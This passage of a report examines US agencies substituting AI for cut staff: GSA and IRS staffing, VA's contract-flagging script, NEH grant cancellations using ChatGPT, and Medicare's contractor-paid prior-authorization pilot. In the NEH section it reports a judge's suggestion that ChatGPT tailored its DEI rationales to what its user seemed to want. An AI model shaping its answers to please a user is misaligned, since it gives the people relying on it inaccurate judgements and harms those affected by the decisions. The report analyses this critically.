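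Rojas's reason is that nobody is left to do the work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument to lawmakers in May 2025, when he said an "AI boom" would partly make up for the IRS's losses, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*. This may fairly describe the choices open to a manager who didn't order the cuts, but it is circular as a justification for the cuts themselves. The administration removes staff because it expects software to do their work. Agencies then let the software work unsupervised because the staff have gone, and nobody has to check at either step whether it does the work well.

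The reasoning isn't circular if the staff shortage has another cause, as it seems to at the trucking agency, or if an agency tests the software before cutting jobs. An agency that caused its own shortage can also fix it by hiring.

### Targets and hiring limits

A cost-cutting team that counts departures can report a success on the day an employee leaves. The costs usually appear later and may come out of another office's budget. The General Services Administration (GSA) manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies. In February 2025, GSA employees described plans to close every regional and field office and consolidate staff into four or five "hubs", according to Michigan Public (2025). Nobody knew how much it would cost to provide hubs big enough for the remaining staff. One employee complained that the people in charge talked about saving money while making expensive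 choices.

The government-wide limit of one new employee for every four who leave also favors software. If four of a manager's examiners retire, she can replace only one, but she can still buy software because a license doesn't count as a hire. She can't hire the other three even if they would do the work better for the same price, so her decision to buy the software is weak evidence of its quality.

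Budget cuts add to the pressure. The president's proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 would have reduced the IRS's annual funding by about 20%. But the effort to save money has also restricted software contracts. In 2025 the Treasury Department began requiring secretary-level approval for all new contracts, and the IRS lost several contracts that supported its AI projects. One was for a translation tool with a glossary of tax terms that staff could improve. Officials responsible for the tool told GAO that nobody had consulted them before canceling the contract.

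### How vendors sell AI to agencies

Vendors gain when agencies move work from employees to software. Their evidence that this is happening is mostly about sales. In its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said nearly 90% of the Fortune 500 had deployed agents built with its simpler development tools, and Salesforce estimated in February that its agent platform had become an $800 million business. Saini also said that private companies were already handing work over. But a company can deploy an agent without letting it make important decisions, and sales figures don't measure how often the agents get things wrong.

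For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four agencies (GSA, VA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security) and read 44 contracts and agreements. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but it shows how these agencies buy AI.

Some agencies decided what they needed and looked for a supplier, while in other cases the vendor brought AI to an agency that hadn't asked for it. GSA, for instance, bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer service chatbot that met no stated requirement. GAO sees advantages in buying this way, because the agency gets new features sooner. But the contract may have no terms on how the AI must perform, which raises the risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability. The agency may also never ask whether it had a problem the tool could solve.

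Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little expertise to judge vendors' offers. At VA, the team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to write useful criteria for comparing bids because it lacked technical experts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool to help local communities draft disaster plans. It used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and then couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. FEMA has since retired the tool.

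A knowledgeable buyer can also turn a product down. VA dropped a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials decided, before the system went into full use, that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. But they didn't write down what they learned, even though VA had other suicide prevention tools in progress. GSA, VA, Defense and Homeland Security had no policy requiring officials to record such lessons, and all four agreed to GAO's recommendation to adopt one.

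### Low introductory prices and the cost of renewal

Since April 2025, GSA has negotiated government-wide discounts through its OneGov program. By June 2026 it had agreements with 20 technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). Agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI, making the services available to almost 3.4 million users. That is more than the federal civilian workforce, so the figure presumably includes military personnel or counts some people more than once. GSA puts the program's savings at $1.15 billion. GSA also runs USAi, a platform that more than 25 agencies use to try out AI models at no cost.

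Cheap access lets employees learn what the tools can do before their agency commits much money, and the discounts may be good value in themselves. But planning permanent staff cuts around a temporary price is risky. GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said in April 2026 that some of the OneGov deals were relatively short-term and that GSA wanted to develop them into longer-term arrangements that benefit both sides (*GSA No. 2 talks 'million hours challenge,' scaling agency AI efforts*, Washington Technology, 2026). Other GSA officials told GAO that new versions of AI models often cost much more than the old ones.

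Suppose an office pays 20 examiners $2 million a year in total. A vendor offers to do the work for $100,000 in the first year, and the office cuts all 20 posts, saving $1.9 million that year. When the contract comes up for renewal, the vendor asks for $1.9 million. If the office accepts, it still spends $100,000 less than it did on the examiners. If it refuses, it has to recruit and train 20 people under a hiring limit while claims pile up, so it might agree to pay even more than the examiners cost. Before the cuts, it could have turned down a high price and kept its examiners.

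In its guidance on buying AI, the White House budget office tells agencies to include contract terms that address dependence on one vendor and to ask for clear pricing. Those terms help most if the agency could leave the vendor. An agency that keeps some experienced examiners has an alternative to the vendor, which it can use in negotiations.

Vendors proposed licensing AI for the Army's new infantry combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The licenses alone would have cost more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of about 1,700 vehicles. The Army, which was free to refuse, rejected the proposal and began looking for cheaper arrangements. Officials on another Army project said buyers often consider the cost of training a model but forget the computing infrastructure it needs afterwards. Licensing and infrastructure costs both reduce *s*, the saving per case in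 the formula from the first section, so an agency that calculates *s* from a first-year discount will overestimate it.

Most of the contracts that GAO reviewed were for services, with the vendor supplying AI capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis. GSA wants to pay for USAi according to use because it expects most employees to use it only lightly, which would make licenses for all of them wasteful. Paying by use makes sense for an occasional writing aid, but if an agency moves its whole caseload onto the software, its bill and the vendor's revenue grow with every file. Paying for a particular result, such as money saved, gives the vendor a further incentive to produce that result, which is a central issue in Medicare's pilot that pays contractors to screen treatments.

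Vendors may gain influence as well as revenue. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told FedScoop that deferring more decisions to AI gives unjust power to the companies that decide the systems' values. A company's engineers can affect thousands of decisions through a choice that no agency official knows about. Their influence depends on how well the agency can test the system and insist on changes, which requires expert staff.

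### The General Services Administration: a chatbot, then a recall

GSA had about 12,000 employees when Trump returned to office. DOGE made the agency one of its main targets and stationed a small group of aides at GSA headquarters. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* that GSA suddenly dismissed more than 1,000 people in February 2025 and aimed to cut its buildings division by 63%. GSA also closed 18F, a unit of 90 to 100 technology specialists who helped agencies build software.

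The following month, GSA gave about 1,500 employees a chatbot called GSAi, which was already in development before DOGE arrived. Around 150 had tried it in a pilot. An internal memo suggested using it to draft emails, summarize text and write code. One employee said it was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers". The memo also told staff not to enter internal work products or personal information, so they couldn't use it for much of the work that departing staff had done. Someone managing a building lease, for example, couldn't give it the documents that the job depends on.

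In *On GSAi* (2025), John Skiles Skinner, a developer who had worked on the tool and then lost his job, described a demonstration for staff. Stephen Ehikian, who was running GSA, asked the chatbot to write a website. It produced a page that said "Welcome to Our Company" and, according to Skinner, didn't comply with federal law. Skinner had reason to be angry, and one bad demonstration is a poor test of a system. He also doubted that DOGE planned to replace people with AI, and thought it just wanted their work to end. Whatever DOGE's motive, the order of events gives no sign that GSA measured what the chatbot could do and then worked out how many people it needed.

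The largest cuts fell on the Public Buildings Service, which manages about 8,500 owned and leased properties. Its workforce shrank by 45% between September 2024 and November 2025, according to a GAO report described in Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026). The service's officials told GAO they had done no workforce planning beforehand. The article also reported that other agencies in these buildings no longer knew whom to contact and had to delay projects.

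The cuts also undermined GSA's plan to save money on property. Goodman and Foley (2025), in *These federal employees were purged by DOGE*, reported that GSA sent landlords more than 800 notices canceling leases, often without telling the agencies that used the space. It later spared more than 480 of those leases. A former GSA official said DOGE had reduced its estimate of the savings from nearly $460 million to $140 million. Another official, who spoke anonymously, said that 131 leases had expired while the government was still in the buildings, exposing agencies to steep fees. The division had lost many of the people who checked when leases ended and arranged the moves.

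In September 2025, GSA asked hundreds of dismissed employees to come back. Some had been paid for seven months without working. GSA formally reversed 392 dismissals, according to GlobeSt's *After Mass Firings, GSA Looks to Rehire Staff* (2026), and the buildings division later approved a hiring plan that prioritized facilities management, purchasing and project management. In August 2026, current and former officials told Government Executive that the division still needed to hire many more people to recover.

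At the same time, GSA was trying to save one million hours of work through automation, Lynch said at a government summit hosted by the software company OpenText on April 14, 2026. He said the agency had identified about 400,000 of those hours and would use them to move people to more valuable tasks, "not replace people", which would also help with "some of the workforce challenges we've had". By June, he was saying that automation had already "unlocked" the same 400,000 hours, and that employees had found another 500,000 by dropping or simplifying work that made no sense.

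The table compares these hours with the staff losses. The comparison is based on 2,080 paid hours a year for each full-time employee and, generously, on GSA saving the same number of hours every year. It uses 2,500 departures from the buildings division, which Government Executive gives as a minimum.

| | Hours a year | Full-time employees |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by automation | 400,000 | 192 |
| Saved by dropping or simplifying work | 500,000 | 240 |
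| GSA's target | 1,000,000 | 481 |
| Lost with buildings staff | 5,200,000 | 2,500 |

Even if GSA reaches its target, it will recover less than a fifth of the working hours it lost when buildings staff left. *GSA Initiates AI Automation Program to Address Workforce Shortages*, a SamSearch page for companies seeking federal business, reports that the whole agency lost nearly 40% of its workforce. The full gap is therefore wider. The page presents the automation drive that followed as an opportunity for AI vendors.

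GSA's own employees found half a million hours of wasted effort, so some of the lost hours may have been unnecessary. The employees could spot the waste because they knew the work, and most of the claimed savings came from them, not from automation. Lynch said the leaner agency hadn't slowed down, but GSA's tenants reported delays to GAO. GAO has told GSA to make a plan for identifying and filling its skills gaps, which would have been more useful before the cuts. GSA published its method as a playbook for other agencies in June 2026.

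### The Internal Revenue Service: fewer people to build and use AI

The IRS had a stronger starting point than GSA, with AI projects dating back to 2008. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active projects in June 2025, up from the 10 that the IRS reported in 2022. The agency's automated phone and chat assistants handled over 5 million sessions in the 2024 tax filing season and nearly 25 million a year later. These figures don't measure how much work the assistants saved, because a taxpayer who doesn't get an answer may call back. The IRS is also developing tools to translate its oldest computer code, some of it in a 60-year-old language, and expects them to reduce its need for specialists in such languages.

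But 61% of the projects were still in development, and the IRS was losing the people who developed them. Between January and May 2025, its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or as part of their duties. Some retired or accepted the resignation offer. The agency dismissed others, including people with advanced AI training, because they were still on probation. It later rehired some of them, but moved many to other jobs left vacant by departures. A separate AI team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and two support contracts, and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects.

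Buying the software also became harder, because about 80% of the agency's AI projects involved contractors and the office that handles contracts lost more than 40% of its staff between May and June. Over the whole year, the IRS lost about 40% of its technology staff and 80% of its executives, according to its chief information officer, cited in Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The IRS was already losing these staff when Bessent told lawmakers that AI would help to fill the gap.

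The IRS still planned to expand its use of AI, but it hadn't worked out which skills it would need or how to get them. A hiring freeze prevented it from using a special authority to recruit data scientists quickly. The team that oversees its AI projects had lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contract support, which left fewer people to notice if a system went wrong. GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk that the agency's AI efforts would fail, though the number of projects had risen slightly to 129 by March 2026. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify its skills gaps and make a plan for closing them.

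One of the threatened projects is a model that ranks tax returns for audit. An official told GAO that the IRS might never use it, because the program may no longer have anyone to conduct the audits. Fewer audits also mean less data on which returns were wrong, which the agency needs to train new models and to update old ones when tax law changes. Officials said that weaker models would make the IRS less able to improve revenue collection or to avoid auditing people whose returns were correct.

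## Choosing contracts and grants to cancel: Veterans Affairs and the humanities endowment

After losing staff, GSA and the IRS looked to software to fill the gaps. DOGE also used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help choose which contracts and grants to cancel. An executive order of February 26, 2025, gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants and, where the law allowed, to end or change them. DOGE staff wrote prompts for this work at VA and at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds historians, writers, museums and archives. None of the people who wrote or used the prompts had worked in government before joining DOGE.

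### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

VA has about 76,000 contracts, many of which support its hospitals and research. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company, started working at VA for DOGE on March 17, 2025. He had no experience in health care and no formal training in AI. The next day, he used AI to help write the first version of a tool that labeled contracts "MUNCHABLE" if VA could supposedly do without them. ProPublica (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing, who all said the code was flawed.

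Lavingia said nobody could review so many contracts by hand in 30 days. At an hour per contract, the job would have taken about 430 people working full-time for a month. VA had nearly 500,000 employees, so it might have managed such a quick review, but only by pulling hundreds of people who understood the contracts away from their usual work.

The script ran each contract through a language model twice. On the first pass, the model was instructed to extract basic facts, such as the contract number and total value. It received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, a few pages that usually contain little more than summary information. According to ProPublica, OpenAI's models can accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because VA already had a contract for it. ProPublica describes the models only as older, inexpensive, general-purpose ones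 from OpenAI.

The tool's most obvious errors came in the first pass, when the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the script had supplied an outdated version of a contract, and sometimes the model picked up an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were already in USASpending, a public database, so the tool didn't need a model to find them. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have noticed the repeated figure. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

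### How the prompt defined work that VA could do without

On the second pass, the model was given the same 10,000 characters and had to decide whether the contract was munchable. Lavingia's main test was how close the work was to patients. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), from the investigative journalism network GIJN, describes the levels of closeness. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, which the model was not supposed to mark as munchable. Level 1 included consultants whose work VA staff couldn't take over. Contracts "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were munchable, as were diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs.

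Lavingia left several key terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits" and DEI. He also asked the model whether prices were reasonable, though it had no information about what the government normally pays. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices on the grounds that they were far removed from patients and VA could "likely" do the work itself. It marked every field "not found" for another contract, then flagged it for lack of evidence of a link to patient care. A person with so little information could have opened the rest of the file. The contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which employees use to move patients safely.

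The prompt also listed tasks that VA staff could supposedly take over easily, and ProPublica found that the model flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason. But VA can take over a contractor's work only if it has qualified staff with time to spare, and the opening pages of a contract don't show whether it does. VA also had a hiring freeze, and Trump officials aimed to cut about 80,000 of its jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that some of the work might be better left to contractors. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said many of these services were cheaper to buy, and that bringing them in-house could draw staff away from patients.

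Lavingia revised the prompt after seeing some of its results. ProPublica found that every clarification based on an earlier mistake dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Such changes would tend to make the list longer, whether or not they made it more accurate. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably told him that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

A crude tool can still help decide which contracts people should read first. False alarms then waste only some reading time, as long as the readers see the whole contract and are free to keep it.

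### From the list to the cancellations

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA said it had canceled nearly 600 contracts overall, but when ProPublica published its findings in June 2025, congressional Democrats had asked for details and not received them. ProPublica's reporters checked public contracting records and interviewed people who knew the work, and confirmed that VA had canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another was for analyzing blood samples for a research project, and a third provided tools to measure and improve nursing care.

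These cancellations don't prove that VA acted because of the tool. If VA had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 of them would have been among the 2,000 on the list. Two dozen is a minimum, so the overlap may be much larger, but DOGE had already been identifying contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived, and a person could have chosen the same ones for other reasons.

The available evidence on how staff could object comes from that earlier round, which predates Lavingia's tool. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had little time to defend a contract, and one recalled having just a few hours. An internal email limited each justification to one sentence of no more than 255 characters, or roughly 40 words. That is enough to explain what a ceiling lift does, but it leaves little room to compare the cost of keeping the maintenance contract with the consequences of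 losing it. ProPublica doesn't report whether the same limits applied to Lavingia's list.

VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said the department's employees made the decisions after multiple reviews by staff that included contracting experts and senior staff. He said VA would not cancel a contract without a contingency plan if the contract provided services to veterans or covered work that VA couldn't do itself. He called the review a "commonsense precedent".

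Lavingia also said that people made the decisions and that no contract ended "without human review". He put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica.

VA had canceled less than a third as many contracts as the tool had flagged, which gives their account some support. Reviewers may have rejected many of the tool's suggestions, although some decisions could still have been pending. But many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. According to GIJN, the reporting led Senate Democrats to call for a federal investigation of the cancellations, including the use of the tool.

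Lavingia had published the code in late March, with Musk's approval, and contractors began asking him how to protect their contracts. Publishing it let outsiders find its faults, but also let contractors see the model's criteria. A company that knew the tool read only the opening pages could try to put the words "direct patient care" there. DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May after he spoke to the magazine *Fast Company* about his work.

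### How the humanities endowment rated its own grants

Subject experts assess applications for NEH grants, program officers make recommendations, and an advisory council reviews them before the agency's chairperson decides. NEH almost never took back a grant. Adam Wolfson, who has worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he remembered involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

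His testimony is part of the evidence in a May ruling by Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), which details how DOGE chose the grants to cancel. In January 2025, Trump had ordered agencies to end DEI programs and stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff responded by rating each grant awarded since January 2021 high, medium or low for its connection to the subjects of those orders, or "N/A" if they saw no connection. Michael McDonald, then the acting chairman, testified that they did this to identify grants for possible termination. The staff were therefore already cooperating with the new policy when they marked grants "N/A".

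Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience managing grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The day after the meeting, Wolfson sent the two men the staff's ratings.

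### The ChatGPT prompt

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "N/A". Using the same prompt each time, he gave ChatGPT a grant's short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond "factually in less than 120 characters" and to begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the applications or the NEH staff's assessments of them.

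The words "at all" meant even a faint connection was enough for a "Yes". The length limit left room for about 20 words of explanation, and ChatGPT had no option to mark a description as too short to judge.

A whaling museum applied for money to design an "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT answered that creating an inclusive experience fit DEI principles. It linked recordings of Boston Pops concerts to DEI because preserving them would share cultural heritage. It answered "Yes" for a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws because the edition would help people understand Roman history and law. For a study of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, it described the lobbying and added "#DEI".

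A more accurate model might have spared the Roman laws grant, but the question itself was also flawed. ChatGPT classified *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labor during the Holocaust, as related to DEI because it amplified marginalized voices. Fox testified that he agreed. Under his broad test, the film did relate to DEI, so a more accurate model could have classified it the same way, and DOGE would still have canceled the grant.

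McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is plausible, because chatbots can tailor their answers to what a user seems to want, but she cited no test of it. Fox could have checked by asking ChatGPT for reasons to keep each grant and comparing the answers.

When staff had marked a grant "N/A", a "Yes" from ChatGPT conflicted with the judgement of people who knew the program. DOGE could also have looked for the model's likely mistakes by opening those applications first. Instead, Fox added ChatGPT's answers to the staff's ratings to make the final lists, with a column headed "DEI Rationale".

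ChatGPT's effect on the total number of cancellations is harder to establish. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 that NEH had awarded under Biden, or less than 3%. McMahon found that DOGE canceled 1,057 grants because its process had marked them as related to DEI. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the "keep" list, so a "Yes" was enough to rule it out. About 400 other grants lost their funding without that label, which suggests that a "No" gave a grant little protection. DOGE might have canceled many of the same grants without ChatGPT, but it would have needed another way to produce a reason for each one so quickly.

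### The acting chairman's objections

McDonald received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations. He later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. He had little time to object. On March 31, Fox wrote to him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that the White House had not applied pressure, and that Fox's claim was a tactic to speed things up.

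On April 1, McDonald replied that DOGE should let the funding continue where the explanation showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE then sent the termination notices from email accounts outside NEH, with McDonald's name at the bottom. He had allowed them to use his name but hadn't typed the signature himself. By April 3, Fox reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organizations had gone out.

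When lawyers later showed McDonald examples from the spreadsheet, he disagreed with several. One project would have digitized historical books with movable flaps so that readers could see how the flaps worked. McDonald said ChatGPT had mischaracterized the grant by describing it as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts". He also saw no connection to DEI in a plan to digitize African American newspapers from California. He still claimed to have been "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and canceled others.

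The cancellations came too late for some recipients to change their plans. Several had taken leave from their jobs or turned down other work because NEH required them to work on their projects full-time.

### What the court ruled

The American Council of Learned Societies, the American Historical Association and the Modern Language Association sued in May 2025. The Authors Guild and several individual recipients brought a second case, and the court combined the two. The government first produced 27 documents as the administrative record. They included nothing about ChatGPT, DOGE's part in the decisions, or who had chosen the grants and how. The court ordered another search, and the government handed over about 3,700 more documents. Fox's prompt became part of the case only because of that order and the plaintiffs' questioning of DOGE staff. According to the American Historical Association's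 *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), the associations used this evidence in March 2026 when they asked for a ruling without a trial.

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on May 7, 2026. She found that Congress had given authority over NEH's grants to its chairperson, so DOGE had no power to choose which ones to cancel. She held that canceling grants because of their perceived connection to DEI was viewpoint discrimination, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also held that the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

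The government had defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out Trump's orders and reduce spending, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). It also argued that it doesn't have to pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that principle but found that it didn't help DOGE. Congress decides what federal money is for, and it had told NEH to support work reflecting the country's diverse heritage, including the culture of minority and tribal communities.

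The government also argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Fox had called those answers an "intermediary step", but the government couldn't identify a case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and kept a grant.

None of these findings makes it illegal for an agency to use a chatbot. The court would probably have ruled the same way if Fox had sorted the grants by hand using the same test. But the saved prompts and answers made it unusually easy to prove that Fox had used that test.

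The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from canceling the grants again on the same grounds. It didn't order immediate payment, and McMahon acknowledged that enforcing payment might require a lawsuit in another court. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, said her group would watch to make sure every grant was restored, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

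On the day of the ruling, WTOP News reported that it was unclear whether the government planned to appeal. The government normally has 60 days to appeal. The ruling binds NEH and DOGE in this case, but judges elsewhere don't have to follow it because it came from a trial court.

### Whether an expert judged the case after the model

NEH's staff did most of their judging before Fox used ChatGPT. McDonald then reviewed the results in a spreadsheet, rather than reading the applications, and objected to some of them. He could still see that some explanations made no sense. He had the legal authority to keep the grants, but DOGE treated his objections as advice it could ignore. The specialists who ran the programs apparently had no part in the final decisions. NEH's chief information officer, who had helped compile the original ratings, told one recipient that staff like him "didn't realize it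 was happening".

VA says its experts reviewed the contracts, but the available evidence doesn't show what they read or how much power they had. If they read each flagged contract in full and could decide to keep it, the tool mainly changed the order of their work. If they saw little more than a label and a 255-character defense of the contract, their position was much like McDonald's. Lavingia's statement that staff corrected the dollar values suggests that somebody checked the list, but a reviewer can correct a dollar value without asking a hospital whether it needs the service. VA could show that experts made the decisions by publishing who reviewed each canceled contract, what they read and why they agreed to end it.

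## Medicare's pilot that pays contractors to screen treatments

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has usually paid for treatments without asking doctors to get permission first. Private insurers often require *prior authorization*, their approval of a treatment before the patient gets it. Some people choose traditional Medicare to avoid this. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026) quotes Mary Langley, a retired Oklahoman, who said she didn't want to be "at the mercy of private insurance companies."

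In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) brought prior authorization to traditional Medicare in six states. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, technology companies use AI and their own clinicians to screen certain treatments. When a company rejects a treatment, it earns a share of the money Medicare would have spent. Few federal employees did this work before, so the pilot mostly puts a contractor's judgement ahead of the treating doctor's.

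### Companies and treatments

CMS assigned one company to each state, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

| State | Company |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter |
| New Jersey | Genzeon |
| Ohio | Innovaccer |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health |
| Texas | Cohere Health |
| Washington | Virtix Health |

The treatments include spinal steroid injections for pain, skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* counts 13 services. Other counts go as high as 41, probably because they list procedures separately. The pilot excludes emergency care, treatments that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients, and treatments where a delay could put the patient at substantial risk.

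CMS could start the pilot without a new law because the Social Security Act already lets the health secretary test new ways of paying for care and waive some of Medicare's requirements, according to the Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The pilot runs until the end of 2031. It changes who checks that a patient qualifies for a treatment, and when they check, but not which treatments Medicare covers.

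### How a request becomes an approval or a denial

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), an Ohio doctor who wants to give a patient a spinal injection sends the patient's records to Innovaccer. She can send them directly or through the Medicare Administrative Contractor (MAC), a private insurer that processes Medicare claims in her region. CMS expects Innovaccer to answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

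If the records meet Medicare's criteria, Innovaccer issues an approval that lasts 120 days. Before the company sends a denial, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation", one of its clinicians must review the request and confirm that the records don't meet the criteria. The guide doesn't require a clinician to confirm approvals, so software can approve requests alone. Cohere Health says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot.

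This arrangement offers more protection than Michigan's did, because a person must check the decisions most likely to hurt patients. But the software may still influence what the clinician looks for, and the guide sets a deadline for the answer and no minimum time for the review.

After a denial, the doctor can send better records as many times as she likes. When she does, she can ask to speak to a company clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. Alternatively, she can give the injection anyway and bill Medicare. The MAC then automatically denies the claim, and she or the patient can appeal. The first appeal goes to the MAC, and later ones can reach an administrative law judge and eventually a federal court. A patient who goes without the injection has no denied claim to appeal, so somebody must risk paying for the treatment before a formal appeal is possible.

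The doctor can also skip prior authorization. The MAC then holds her claim while the company asks for the records, which she has 45 days to provide. If she sends nothing, the MAC denies the claim. Otherwise, a clinician reviews the records, and the company tells the MAC whether to pay. The guide never requires a federal employee to read the file before a denial.

### What a denial is worth to the contractor

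A company earns money only from denials. For a denied request, CMS calculates the payment as

payment = *B* × (1 − *D*) × 25% × *Q*

Here *B* is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare has recently paid in that state for a visit that includes the treatment. *D* is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in the state in 2025. Including it keeps the company from being paid for savings Medicare was already making. *Q* depends on the company's quality score for the quarter. The company gets the full payment for a score of 85% or more, 95% of it for a score from 60% to 84%, and 90% for anything lower. When the company denies a claim after the treatment, CMS replaces *B* with the amount of that claim.

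The company gets no payment for a denial if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval. If a claim later succeeds on appeal, CMS takes back any money it paid for the denial. The company can earn only one payment for the same patient and treatment, however many times the doctor asks, and it pays for every review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this encourages companies to get the decision right the first time.

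An example with invented figures shows how strong that encouragement is. Suppose *B* is $1,000 for a spinal injection, *D* is 10% and the company has a top quality score. A denial that stands earns the company $225. The company spends an average of $50 on having a clinician check the denial and on handling any further requests. The patient's case is borderline, so a careful clinician could either approve or deny the injection.

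The company earns nothing if it approves the injection. If it denies the injection, its profit depends on how often doctors get such denials overturned. The table shows the average profit from a denial under the pilot's rule, which only withholds the payment when a denial is overturned, and under a stricter rule that also fines the company $200.

| Share of denials overturned | Payment withheld | Payment withheld and $200 fine |
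|---|---|---|
| 10% | $152.50 | $132.50 |
| 40% | $85.00 | $5.00 |
| 70% | $17.50 | −$122.50 |

Under the pilot's rule, denying borderline requests is profitable for the company until doctors get about 78% of the denials overturned. With the fine, that threshold falls to about 41%. Some doctors give up on contesting wrong denials, so the share overturned can be lower than the share that were wrong. If every denial were wrong and 60% of doctors gave up, the company would still make $85 per denial.

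The quality score adds a different kind of penalty, because it applies to every payment in the quarter. In the example, falling from the top score to the bottom one costs only $22.50 per denial, but a company with 10,000 paid denials would lose $225,000, as much as it earns from 1,000 of them. That could deter a company close to a cutoff from making wrong denials, provided the score reflects them. More mistakes don't reduce payments to a company already in the bottom group, so CMS has to rely on its other powers there. It can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove the company from the pilot.

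CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to documents described in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. CMS could remove much of that incentive by paying a flat fee for each review, whether the treatment is approved or denied, and deducting money for both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials. It would then have to pay for reviews that saved no money, which it avoids under the current arrangement.

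### The case for screening treatments

Doctors have a financial motive too, because traditional Medicare pays them for each treatment. A clinic that gives unnecessary injections earns more than one that doesn't, and its patients take the risks of a procedure that won't help them. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, told NewsNation that the pilot's purpose was "not to deny care" but to protect people from treatments that "some unscrupulous doctor" wants to give them.

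The pilot's supporters cite an estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little benefit, a figure quoted in National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The health department's inspector general has warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, raising major concerns about fraud.

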